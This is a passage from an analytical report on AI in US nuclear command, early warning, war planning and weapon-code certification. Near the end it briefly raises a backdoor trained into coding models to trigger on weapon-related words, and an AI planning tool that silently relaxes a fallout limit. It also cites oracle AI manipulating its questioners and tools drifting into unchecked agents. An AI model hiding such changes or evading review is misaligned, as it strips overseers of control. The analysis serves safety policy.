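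Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites must be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, but that other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat similar to a missile engine's. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 conferences, about two a week, to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. They held another 3,703 routine ones. If each false detection had counted as a surety failure, the system would have failed constantly, and the easiest remedy would have been to make the sensors less sensitive. A workable rule would have to apply to the assessment that reaches decision-makers rather than to each detection.

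### Four false alarms

| Alarm | What the machines reported | What stopped the error |
|---|---|---|
| United States, November 1979 | A mass Soviet attack, with about 1,400 missiles | Satellites and radars showed nothing when officers looked at their data directly |
| United States, June 1980 | Missile counts that jumped between figures such as 2, 200 and 2,020 | NORAD's own display was clear, and no sensor had detected a launch |
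| Soviet Union, September 1983 | Five American missiles | The duty officer thought five was too few for a real attack and distrusted the new system |
| Russia, January 1995 | A rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile | Further tracking showed that it was not heading for Russia |

The 1979 alarm, usually blamed on a training tape, came from software that simulated a Soviet attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The software was running in a test of NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live display. Engineers could never reproduce the exact failure. During the alarm, NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president on board.

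*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House memos, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation of the incident to President Carter. Brown reported that officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed anomalies within a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. Officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

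Other accounts are less reassuring. Records later published by the National Security Archive indicate that eight minutes after the missiles appeared, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Kimball (2019) writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had an interest in defending the system, so the error may have got further than his memo suggests.

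The 1980 alarms had a much simpler cause, a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts in the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) explains that NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and stayed clear. The sensor readings appeared on the same display boards as the false counts, so duty officers suspected an error from the start.

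In 1983, Stanislav Petrov had much less information. A Soviet satellite had probably mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile engines, and ground radars could not yet have seen the supposed missiles. In 1995, Russian radar crews detected a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the radar crews did not receive the notice. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who opened the briefcase used for nuclear orders.

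None of these alarms contradicts the first step of the argument. No machine armed or launched anything, and a nuclear strike would still have required many human decisions after each warning.

The second step is weaker, because warnings also triggered action. In 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command was instructed to alert bomber crews after any indication of an attack. On June 3, crews were starting their engines within minutes of the first false count. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off because officers had called an emergency conference, even though NORAD's commander had by then confirmed that there was no threat. People carried out these steps, but under a rule that left them little to decide.

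Hart and Goldwater defend the bomber alert as a prudent way to protect the aircraft, and crews could reverse it, but an adversary might misread such preparations. The National Security Archive reports that an American official would not rule out a chain reaction in which Soviet officers reacted to the US alert and prompted further American steps. It also cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argues that the outcome could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or political tensions had been high.

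A warning also determines how long people have to think. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false report of a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. William Odom, a White House military aide, said the report made him wonder how to use the last four or five minutes before impact.

The third step fails for a different reason. Brown and the two senators credited people with stopping the American errors, but those people succeeded largely because engineers had given them independent data to check. In 1980, an officer with only the faulty display would have had little to go on except the odd pattern of numbers. The design of the warning system therefore helped prevent a mistaken launch, although surety rules do not recognise that role. Petrov is the exception, because his success depended on his own scepticism.

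### One model for two sensors

Dual phenomenology, the pairing of heat-sensing satellites with radars, is meant to provide independent data. Suppose each sensor raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 events, and their errors are independent. The chance that both falsely report the same attack is:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose a learned fusion model combines the two sets of data, and officers see only its conclusion. If the model invents agreement between the sensors once in 10,000 events, the chance of a false confirmation becomes approximately:

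0.000001 + 0.0001 = 0.000101

That is about 100 times the original risk. Because almost all of the risk now comes from the model, halving both sensors' false-alarm rates would reduce the total by less than 1 per cent. To avoid doubling the original risk, the model could falsely report agreement no more than once in a million events. Demonstrating that rate would take about three million failure-free trials.

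A fusion model might also catch some attacks that officers would miss or detect late if they waited for both sensors to confirm. If each sensor misses one attack in 100 and their misses are independent, at least one sensor will miss about two attacks in 100. A good model might detect some of these by combining two weak signals. Officers could get this benefit and still keep the separate sensor displays beside the model.

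The 1980 network was only partly separated in this way. Satellites and a radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four main command posts, which also received NORAD's analysis. The remaining sensors, including the radars that would track land-based missiles, sent data only to NORAD. Such dependencies are easy to miss in modern systems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems* warns that connections in digital equipment are less obvious than wires and pipes, and that unrecognized connections can reduce the benefit of redundant parts.

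Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have believed the 1979 alarm. A realistic simulation contains everything that sensors would report in a real attack, so someone has to look beyond the data to realize that it is false. This holds if the AI gets its data from the computer contaminated with the simulation. But the source of the AI's data may matter more than its intelligence. The real satellites and radars were working in 1979 and showed nothing, so an AI that read them directly could have noticed the mismatch, as officers did.

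Two sensors can confirm that a missile was launched, but not why. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from a submarine during troop training, and the projected path of one seemed to reach the United States. The missile was real, as was the rocket detected in 1995. A second sensor could refine the estimated path, but deciding whether a launch is hostile also requires knowledge of politics, exercises and advance notices.

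### Instruments that people must rely on

Reactor regulation offers the strongest precedent for counting early warning and decision support as surety-critical, because regulators give some instruments a high grade on the grounds that a human has to act on their readings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.97 sorts the measurements operators use during an accident according to their purpose.

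| Type | What the measurement is for |
|---|---|
| A | Planned manual actions that safety systems need in order to do their job, where no automatic control exists |
| B | Checking that the plant is maintaining critical safety functions, such as cooling the core |
| C | Detecting a breach, or a possible breach, of the barriers that contain radioactive material |
| D | Checking how individual safety systems are performing |
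| E | Estimating how much radioactive material is escaping |

The guide's 1983 revision also set three design categories. Type A instruments had to meet Category 1, the strictest, which required redundant channels, backup power and proof that the equipment would work in accident conditions. Category 2 was less demanding, and Category 3 allowed high-quality commercial equipment. Later revisions set the requirements by type instead, and the latest adds Type F for accidents that have damaged the fuel.

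For cockpit displays, FAA guidance in Advisory Circular 25-11B sets these limits on showing a false attitude, meaning how far the aircraft is pitching or rolling:

- On both pilots' main displays, it must be extremely improbable, the limit for catastrophic failures (one in a billion per flight hour).
- On one main display, it must be extremely remote, the limit for hazardous failures (one in 10 million).
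- On the standby display, it must be remote, the limit for major failures (one in 100,000).

False attitude readings on both of an aircraft's main displays rank as worse than losing both displays, because a pilot with two blank screens knows to use the standby instrument.

Under these rules, information is no less critical because a human acts on it. A Type A instrument gets its grade because no automatic system will take the required action if the operator is misled. Likewise, no machine may make the president's decision, so it depends on what the president and advisers believe.

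The comparison with reactors has limits. A reactor's manual safety actions are meant to make the plant safer, whereas a mistaken missile launch is the disaster that warning officers are trying to avoid causing. That is a reason for stricter rules. Reactor operators can also measure pressure with a gauge, but nobody can measure an adversary's intentions, which makes it hard to write a rule for a tool that estimates them.

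A workable version would give the top grade to the sensor data and displays that officers must rely on to confirm an attack. Learned components could not currently meet that grade, so they would not be used there, but they could still run alongside as an optional aid. An AI tool would move into the top grade if officers could no longer confirm an attack without it.

### Extending the strict rules

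Shanahan wants leaders to demand a thorough examination of AI's risks in every part of nuclear decision-making, because AI may give them false confidence in what they are reading. This would extend scrutiny well beyond the weapon, but would not necessarily extend the coding rules that apply to arming software.

In 2023, Saltini made a stricter proposal, that all nine nuclear-armed states stop adding neural networks to critical NC3 systems until the technology was fully explainable and its technical problems were solved. Saltini imagined a US-Chinese war in 2029 in which a warning model with a perfect record on test launches gives a false warning of a barrage of Chinese submarine-launched missiles. A human operator assesses the warning but has no time for further checks, and the United States retaliates.

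The scenario shows why a human in the chain may not be enough, but the proposal would be hard to carry out. "Fully explainable" has no agreed test, and a developer could pass a weak test with explanations that sound plausible but are false. A ban on neural networks would also treat a small filter that flags faulty sensors the same as a model that advises on retaliation, unless the states agreed on which systems were critical.

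US government commitments leave the boundary unclear. Lin notes that the 2022 nuclear policy promised human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Early warning informs those decisions, but a policy statement that Congress passed for fiscal 2025 protects human action in executing them. Lin says it is unclear whether the "loop" that humans must stay in includes assessing early warnings.

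### Grading tools by risk

Lin proposes six conditions that make a use of AI less risky, rather than a single boundary. They cannot be reduced to one score, but a use that meets more of them is more likely to make sense. They might apply to three kinds of tool as follows.

| Condition | Predicting missile maintenance | Filtering out false missile tracks | Judging whether an attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
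| Mistakes do little harm | Usually | No | No |
| Businesses do something similar | Yes | Partly, with other kinds of radar | No |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Very little | Very little |
| The output can be compared with the truth | Yes, by inspecting the part | Partly, using test launches | Only when it is too late |
| The rest of the system works without it | Yes | Only if officers keep the unfiltered tracks | Yes, if the ordinary displays remain |
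| Something can limit the worst failure | Yes, a later test | Perhaps a second sensor | Only doubt before an order |

The conditions separate the easy cases well. They are less helpful for borderline cases, because Lin doesn't say how much each condition should count, and a long review period would not make up for a catastrophic worst case. For high-stakes tools, it would be sensible to make some conditions compulsory, such as the requirement that officers can work without the tool.

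The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* also proposes stricter oversight of AI systems whose failure could affect escalation or the credibility of deterrence. It rates early warning and decision support as higher-stakes than AI models of how warheads age. The Pentagon and the agency that maintains US warheads would write the framework together, and the Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would apply it.

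The Federation's proposal is more specific about testing. Assessors would measure how often a model makes things up when given data similar to what it would process in service. They would also simulate attacks on the model and its operators, and watch operators use it while tired, distracted or under pressure. That last test would address Boeing's mistake with MCAS of assuming that pilots would respond correctly. However, the proposal sets no pass mark, so an agency that wanted a tool could run every test and still adopt the tool after poor results.

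### A limit on accidental launches

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) suggest that states agree to keep the whole system's risk of an accidental nuclear launch below a set limit, for example one in 10 million a year, and let each state decide how to meet it. This is a change from Saltini's earlier proposal. Saltini and Pan now argue that banning certain kinds of AI, or simply promising to keep humans in the loop, creates a false sense of security because neither guarantees a low risk.

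Saltini and Pan model their approach on reactor regulation. US regulators began calculating the probability of whole accident sequences with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. By 1986 they had a benchmark that large releases of radioactive material should occur, on average, less than once per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan compare this approach to requiring a parachute to open above 5,000 feet without specifying whether a ripcord or an automatic device opens it.

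To estimate the risk, analysts would draw an event tree, which starts with an error and branches each time a safeguard works or fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI tool produces false threat data once in ten years. Other systems fail to correct it one time in 100, officers then fail to catch it one time in 100, and leaders order a launch because of it one time in 1,000:

1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000,000 per year

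This is well within the limit. But if the officers check the warning on a display that the same tool has processed, they might miss the error half the time. The risk then rises to one in 2 million a year, five times the limit. An event tree is useful for finding such weak points, even if nobody trusts the final number.

There is little reason to trust the number. The United States has had a missile-warning network for about 65 years without an accidental launch. If the risk was constant, that record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a rate above about 4.6 per cent a year, which is 460,000 times the proposed limit. Any lower figure would depend on estimates of how software and frightened people behave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's technical basis for analysing hazards in digital safety systems excludes risk quantification from its scope. It notes that digital technology changes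 too fast to build up the operating history that older equipment has, and that failures often come from mistakes in design and development.

Saltini and Pan accept that these methods handle human and organizational failures poorly, and they want to keep layers of independent safeguards as well. They also argue that if states cannot calculate the risk with confidence, the attempt will at least have shown that promises of human control are inadequate. That is a good reason to do the analysis, but it does little to justify certifying a tool because its calculated risk falls below a threshold.

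An international limit would also be hard to verify. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) reports that states do not yet share definitions of terms such as "human control", which makes common standards harder to develop. A limit stated as a probability would be more precise, but outsiders would have to trust a calculation based on secret designs. Lin thinks agreements to restrict AI in nuclear systems cannot be verified even with inspections, because what a program does would be easy to disguise.

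### Whether strict certification would delay better warning

The strongest objection to all these proposals is that better AI might prevent false alarms, but strict certification could keep it out of service for years. Agahi describes tools that could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI is not about to start a nuclear war. If the people and machines already in the system are the greater danger, delaying a tool that would help them prolongs that danger.

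The four false alarms suggest that the drawbacks of excluding machine learning would be limited. Engineers addressed the 1980 fault with error-detecting codes and a new format for test messages, and the 1979 fault by moving tests off the live system. Neither fix needed machine learning. Norway's notice might have prevented the 1995 alarm if it had reached the radar crews. The 1983 alarm is the best case for machine learning, because a well-trained model might have learned to distinguish sunlight on clouds from a missile engine. It might also have failed if its training data contained no similar reflections.

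A tool that filters out false alarms may also filter out a real one. Brown raised a related concern in 1980, when he told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a genuine attack. A filter would reduce that danger by showing officers fewer false alarms, but only if it rarely discarded warnings of real missiles. How often it would do so is hard to measure without real attacks to test it on.

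Purchasing rules have been blamed for delays to warning computers before, but GAO found no evidence that they were the cause. Hart and Goldwater wrote that a typical upgrade to these computers took five to seven years, and that most of the equipment was obsolete before anybody used it. They wanted to exempt the computers from the normal purchasing procedures. NORAD's upgrade got through approval and purchasing in the usual 34 months, but the whole project was on course to take 155 months when 64 was typical. GAO blamed divided management and an order to use standard military computers that were unsuitable.

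Certification could cause longer delays than purchasing rules did, because there is no agreed method for certifying learned software at the highest levels. For now, applying arming-software rules to every warning tool would effectively ban learned software from those tools. A narrower rule covering only the data and displays officers must rely on would let developers test an AI filter alongside the existing system and build up a record of its performance before anyone depended on it.

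### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes fail-safe reviews that examine the whole system without first deciding which parts are surety-critical. In these reviews, independent experts periodically look for ways nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. The organization wants every nuclear-armed state to extend these reviews to AI, including AI that supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting.

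Such a review could find problems that two separate sets of rules both miss. In 1980, weapon engineers would have had no reason to examine NORAD's test messages, and their designers were not responsible for how bomber crews would respond if one looked like an attack. A reviewer who followed the message from NORAD to the airfield could have noticed that a test message might look like an attack and that bomber crews might act on it.

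The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI may undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that a system behaves largely as designed and that testers can adequately check it. If developers update software every month, a review done every few years would also soon be out of date. States could address this by reviewing tools when they undergo major changes as well as on a regular schedule.

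## War plans, targeting data and AI-written code

Warning tools affect whether a president orders a nuclear attack, while planning tools affect which attacks the president can choose from and where each weapon goes. US planners have used computers for this work since 1960, so AI would be added to a process that is already highly automated. Air Force surety rules protect targeting data once it is inside a weapon system but impose much lighter requirements on the software that produces it. The rules are stricter for the weapon's own code, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

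### How computers made the first war plans

In December 1960, planners finished the first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), which combined the nuclear forces of the different US services. Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, reports that it had 1,043 aim points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. A formerly top-secret account, Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), describes how a joint staff with 186 posts made the second plan, SIOP-63, which took effect in August 1962:

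1. The staff started from a list of about 12,000 installations in communist countries and put the strategically important ones into a database on computer tape.
2. They gave each installation a value according to how much it mattered to the plan's tasks, such as destroying nuclear forces.
3. A computer grouped neighbouring installations into "target islands" and calculated the fewest aim points that would do the required damage.
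4. Planners matched a bomber or missile to each aim point and estimated its chance of getting there. If the chance was low, they changed the route or chose another weapon.
5. Military commands wrote detailed flight plans, and a computer resolved conflicts in timing so that one explosion would not destroy the next weapon to arrive.
6. The staff produced a timing sheet for each bomber or missile.

The number of weapons depended on probabilities that people had to supply. The State Department's *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS*, which sets out principles for the first plan, told planners to use realistic figures for each type of delivery vehicle and to assign only as many weapons as they needed. If each weapon has a chance *p* of reaching and destroying its target, and weapons succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* weapons succeeds is:

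1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

SIOP-63 called for a 90 per cent chance of severe damage to bomber bases and known missile sites. If planners assume that *p*, the chance that one weapon causes such damage, is 0.70, two weapons give 91 per cent, which is enough. If they assume 0.65, two weapons give only 88 per cent, so a small change in one assumption increases the number of weapons needed from two to three.

Officers argued about these inputs. Representatives of the Atlantic and Pacific commands complained that the methods gave enemy forces a high chance of success and American forces a low one, and that the plan therefore required too many weapons. The Navy also wanted target values to reflect the needs of every command, not just Strategic Air Command. A learned model estimating the same figures could have changed the size of the plan without anyone arguing about them.

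### Today's planning network

In the 1990s, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the military moved its war-planning system from a mainframe to a network of smaller computers and merged 24 databases into one. A single database eliminates contradictory copies, but a wrong entry reaches every program that uses the database, and there is no second copy to check it against.

The system's successor is the Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN), which Strategic Command uses to plan both in advance and during a crisis (Welsh, 2014, *Battle management working to improve nuclear scenario planning*). One part of it handles planning for all US strategic nuclear forces, according to the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E. Newell, in *Battle Management tests USSTRATCOM deterrence software*, counts 17 applications from five contractors and notes that nobody can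 fully test how they work together without real classified data.

The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) describes using continuous delivery for a later version of ISPAN, with developers releasing frequent updates after largely automated testing. The Air Force's manual 91-119 bars this method for nuclear-critical software because it would bypass the independent reviewers. Attack-planning software can therefore change much faster than the software that carries out an attack.

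Nuclear planning starts with the president's guidance, according to Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine that the Pentagon released in 2020. Intelligence agencies identify targets and study how vulnerable they are, and Strategic Command draws up a list. Planners then choose each weapon's yield and detonation height, taking fallout into account. Commanders must also be able to plan quickly for targets that emerge during a war. The Joint Chiefs list rapid retargeting among the strengths of land-based missiles, which in the early 1960s generally had two preset targets each.

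Faster planning leaves less time to notice mistakes. In 1962 the staff spent more than three months matching weapons to targets, and the commands took until late May to return their flight plans. This delay meant that many people handled each target before the plan took effect, though nobody intended it as a safeguard. General Cotton aims to use AI to answer a president's request for options within minutes, which would remove most of that time.

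Cotton's remarks, among the clearest public statements about AI in nuclear planning, describe a goal rather than a tool already in use. Shanahan warns that AI models outside nuclear systems can also influence nuclear decisions. His examples are image-recognition models in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme that began in 2017, and language models that help staff define a problem or analyse a mission.

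### The mission-planning exemption

Under manual 91-119, the Department of the Air Force protects targeting data as a critical signal, one of the messages that help ready a weapon. Only one member of an aircrew may enter targets at a time. If a software failure has compromised the stored target location, the system must prevent the weapon from arming.

The same part of the manual exempts aircraft mission planning software from nuclear safety design certification, on the grounds that the operator establishes human intent by entering the targeting data into the weapon system. Because the wording covers only aircraft, software that prepares targets for missiles could, on a literal reading, need certification if it counts as part of the weapon system. It is unclear from the public text whether ISPAN does.

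The exemption has a good practical basis. Planners have to update routes for weather, fuel and newly discovered air defences, and they do this on ordinary computers, which the manual bans from any role that could affect a critical signal. Certifying every update would be slow, and a crew with an outdated route might fly into a missile battery. A bad plan also cannot arm anything by itself, because the crew still has to consent to prearming and release. Commanders can also recall a bomber, but not a missile.

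The reasoning works well when an operator enters one target by hand. The operator reads a position from an order, types it in and checks the display against the order. An operator who does this carefully knows where the weapon will strike, so it makes sense to treat the entry as a deliberate choice.

It works much less well when the operator loads a file. Suppose a bomber carries 12 cruise missiles, each with 50 turning points, and each turning point has a latitude, longitude, altitude and time. The file then contains 2,400 values. Reading them at three seconds each would take two hours, and the operator still couldn't tell whether most of them were sensible. The operator intends to load the approved file but has no particular intention about individual values, such as those for turning point 31 of the seventh missile.

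The manual requires the system to detect improper entries and tell the operator about them. This would catch a latitude of 95 degrees but not a valid latitude for the wrong town. A better safeguard would be to show the operator a list of the 12 targets, with a name and a map for each, produced from the signed order instead of the planning file. The operator could check 12 places in a few minutes and would see any disagreement between the order and the file.

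### One wrong coordinate

Suppose an image-recognition model searches satellite photographs for garages that hide mobile missile launchers. It labels a bus depot as one of these garages and records the depot's position. The real garage is 11 kilometres away, a difference of about 0.1 degrees of latitude.

| Stage | What someone or something compares | Can it reveal the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst reviews the image | The model's label and the building in the photograph | Yes, if the analyst looks closely |
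| Planning software calculates an aim point | The position, nearby targets and available weapons | No |
| A base receives the mission file | The file's digital signature and the approved version | No |
| An operator loads the file | Each value and its permitted range | No |
| The weapon validates its navigation | Its predicted path and the stored target | No |

Only the first check compares the coordinate with the outside world. The later checks compare it with another copy or with a rule about its form. They are still worthwhile because they would catch an intruder's change to the file or a memory fault that altered a digit, but they would not catch a well-formed coordinate that was wrong from the start.

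Planning software can also make the effects of such an error worse. A program that minimizes the number of aim points might group the bus depot with a genuine target nearby and place the aim point between them. The plan would then include a strike on the depot, and the genuine target would suffer less damage than the planners expected.

Navigation validation, the last check before detonation, confirms that a guided weapon is on course for an authorized target. Department of the Air Force Manual 91-118 requires a guided bomb to receive a validation signal after it leaves the aircraft and before it can arm. The guidance unit must withhold the signal if the bomb cannot reach the specified target area. The chance of a false signal must be below one in 1,000 per missile.

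This is a strong protection against a drifting guidance system, but not against the mistake in this example, because the weapon's only information about the target is what planners gave it. The depot counts as "authorized" because the right people approved it as a target.

### Reviewing a thousand aim points

One mistaken building may sound unlikely, but a war plan contains many aim points. Suppose a model supplies 1,000 of them and gets 0.5 per cent wrong, and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of the errors. The expected number that survive is:

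1,000 × 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.5

If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one survives is about 39 per cent. A second reviewer who also catches 90 per cent, and whose misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, cuts the expected number of surviving errors to 0.05 and the chance that any survive to about 5 per cent.

That improvement depends on the second reviewer having different evidence. If both reviewers look at the same photograph, already marked with the model's label and outline, whatever misled the first may well mislead the second. In the worst case, the second reviewer catches no further errors and the expected number stays at 0.5. The second reviewer should therefore work from another source, such as a radar image or ground reports, without seeing the model's answer.

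Even the 90 per cent figure may be too high. The West Point cadets who identified aircraft rejected about 92 per cent of wrong AI advice, but the AI was wrong about half the time. Reviewers would have little reason to stay alert with a model that is wrong once in 200 cases, because they could approve everything and be right 99.5 per cent of the time.

Supervisors could measure how well a reviewer catches errors by planting known ones. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is about 60 per cent, and the reviewer would miss two of the five errors expected from the model. Supervisors should plant the errors in a separate copy of the list, because the false alarm of 1979 began when test data reached a live system.

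After one review at the assumed rates, each aim point has a one in 2,000 chance of being wrong. This is within the limit of one in 1,000 for a false navigation signal, but that limit is not strict enough for aim points. A wrong coordinate sends a working weapon to the wrong place, whereas a false signal does harm only if the weapon has also gone off course.

Human analysts also choose wrong targets. If people working without the model got 2 per cent of the positions wrong, using it would reduce the expected number of surviving errors from two to 0.5, provided that reviewers stayed equally careful. That would be a good reason to use the model, but it would also be worth spending some of the time saved on a second, independent review.

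### The options that reach the president

AI can influence a war plan even if it makes no factual mistakes, because planning also requires deciding which attacks are worth preparing. The 16 options in the first SIOP differed mainly in how much warning time they assumed. According to Burr, the first was an immediate launch of the forces on alert, and the last assumed 28 hours to launch all forces.

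SIOP-63 had five main attack options and, with variations such as sparing particular countries, allowed as many as 4,000 courses of action. The staff did not prepare the five equally. They were instructed to settle any conflict over forces in favour of the largest attack. One of the most limited options, a strike on nuclear forces alone after warning of an enemy attack, had the lowest priority because planners thought its use unlikely. Strategic Air Command also records that an aircraft might need a different target under each option, and that the staff worked longer days to finish.

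The labour of preparing plans therefore helped determine what a president could order. Richard Nixon was the first president to ask the Pentagon directly for limited nuclear options, and Burr notes that they became available only in the late 1970s and early 1980s. AI could ease this problem by reducing the work needed to prepare each additional option. A president who wanted to spare cities, or to strike one base and stop, might then have a plan for doing so.

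A planning tool can also narrow the president's options. Suppose it generates 500 possible attacks and shows the staff the five that score highest. The president can choose freely among the plans that reach the emergency conference, but the scoring rule has already removed 495. If the score measures expected damage to targets, small strikes will rank badly and waiting will not appear at all. This can happen without anyone intending it, and a staff officer who sees five well-prepared plans has little reason to ask what was left out.

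Limits on a plan need similar care. In 1962 planners could not keep fallout on countries near the Soviet Union and China within the permitted dose in every case, even after they changed weapons and raised the height of explosions. The Joint Chiefs, who knew of the failure, told the planners to keep trying while the Joint Staff re-examined the limits. An AI tool that relaxed a limit to find a workable plan, without reporting it, would take the decision about whether to change the limit away from the Joint Chiefs.

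Shanahan wants US leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever staff use generative AI in assessments that help develop nuclear courses of action. Disclosure would help a president decide how hard to question an option, but it wouldn't show whether the tool had left other options out. Planners could also record what the tool rejected and why, and maintain a few options that people had prepared without it, including one for delaying a response.

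### AI-written code and configuration files

A model can also affect a weapon by writing some of the code that runs on it. This is easier to justify than putting a neural network in the path of a critical signal, because reviewers can audit an ordinary program whether a person or a model wrote it.

Manual 91-119 does not mention AI programming tools, but it generally covers software that any technology generates automatically from a design. The Department of the Air Force applies the same audit rule to generated source code as to other source code. Reviewers may use design documents and models as evidence but not as the sole basis for their judgment, so an AI's description of a program it wrote could not replace reading the program.

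The Air Force does not certify aircraft mission planning software or most programming tools. It requires an independent review of generated nuclear-critical code, but leaves the operator responsible for the targets in the planning software. Applying the code rule to targets would mean independently reviewing the planning tool's output, without having to certify the tool.

Some coding mistakes are easy to find. The manual requires that two flipped bits never turn one valid command or state into another. If an AI chose 01 for "locked" and 10 for "unlocked", it would break this rule, and a short program could detect the mistake by comparing every pair of values. A flaw that makes a safing command fail only when it arrives at the same moment as another message is much harder to find. AI can also write code faster than people can audit it, so reviewers may have less time to look for such flaws.

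The manual says developers should use mature tools from a reputable source, and the Air Force may reject a tool or supplier based on intelligence about threats. When developers buy compilers or other tools that turn source code into machine code, they must do so "blind", or by another method that keeps the toolmaker from learning that the tools are for a nuclear weapon system. This makes it harder for a toolmaker to target the weapon with malicious code.

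The wording of this rule may not cover an AI coding assistant, because the assistant writes source code, but the rule's purpose clearly applies. An online assistant would defeat that purpose, because its provider would receive the developer's requests and could see words such as "prearm" in them. Running a standard copy of the model on an isolated network would solve that problem, but it would not remove a flaw that someone had trained into every copy to appear only when a request contained such words.

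Independent review is the main defence against such a flaw. The reviewers must work for a different organization from the developers, assemble their own verification tools and keep their test methods secret. However, the manual does not specify whether both organizations may use the same AI model. If they do, the reviewers' copy may miss a mistake that the developers' copy made. If the model runs online, its provider could also receive both the weapon's code and the secret tests.

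AI-written material could also enter through configuration files, a less obvious route. Like a neural network's weights, these files can count as software under the manual, so an AI-written one may need the same scrutiny as a program. In test equipment software, however, a change to constants that only alters a test's limits does not appear to trigger a new independent review by itself.

Suppose an AI tool analyzes maintenance records and recommends that a test of a safety switch accept 26 to 30 volts instead of 27 to 29, because the narrower range rejects too many good switches. An engineer changes only those two numbers in the test program. A damaged switch that reads 26.5 volts would now pass. The Air Force could guard against this by requiring an independent review of any change that makes a test easier to pass.

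## Advisory-only AI as a rule, and how it erodes

An advisory-only rule protects people's freedom to reject an AI's advice, at least formally. An engineer can reject its proposal to widen a test limit, and an officer can reject its warning of an attack. Governments have made similar promises about nuclear weapons, but most cover the launch decision and not the advice that informs it. Experience in war, medicine and insurance also suggests that people can keep the right to reject a machine's advice long after they have stopped exercising that right.

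### What the rule requires

Under an advisory-only rule, an AI's output goes to a person, and nothing that affects a surety-critical function follows unless that person decides on it. Three conditions have to hold:

1. No machine acts on the output directly.
2. No order, procedure or performance target obliges the person to follow it.
3. The person has enough time, skill and separate evidence to reach a different answer.

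Engineers can check the first condition by inspecting the wiring and the software. The other two depend on staffing, training and management, so they can fail without anyone changing the system.

The advisory-only rule is stricter than a requirement to keep a "human in the loop", though people often treat the two as the same. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, takes its definition from a 2012 Pentagon policy, under which a human operator must select and authorize specific targets. An operator under orders to approve whatever the machine proposes could arguably meet that definition. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts unless someone vetoes it.

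| Arrangement | What happens if the person does nothing? | What happens if the AI is switched off? |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory-only | No action follows | The person decides from other evidence |
| Human in the loop | No action follows | Work may stop, if people only approve what the AI proposes |
| Human veto | The AI's choice goes ahead | The AI can no longer act |
| Ban on AI | There is no AI output to act on | Nothing changes |

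### Oracles, tools and agents

AI safety researchers have debated a similar rule since at least 2012, mostly for far more capable systems. That year Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Thinking Inside the Box*, a study of "oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They considered precautions such as physically isolating the oracle and resetting it after each question, so that it could not pursue a plan across several answers. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI free to act, but could still be dangerous, partly because it might manipulate the people who question it.

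Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in an essay the same year. His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a good route, along with alternatives, but is not designed to get anyone to drive it. An agent would calculate the route and then take it. A program that ranks strike options for planners would be a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would push people to turn tools into agents. An agent does not have to wait for a human, and an AI that can choose which data to collect or which calculation to run next will also learn and reason better. If a tool takes one second to produce an assessment and an officer takes five minutes to check it, making the tool ten times faster saves only 0.9 seconds, while removing the check saves 300 seconds. The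 faster the tool gets, the more the human looks like the cause of the delay. Commercial AI has largely developed as Gwern predicted, from chatbots that only answered questions to systems that run programs and operate computers.

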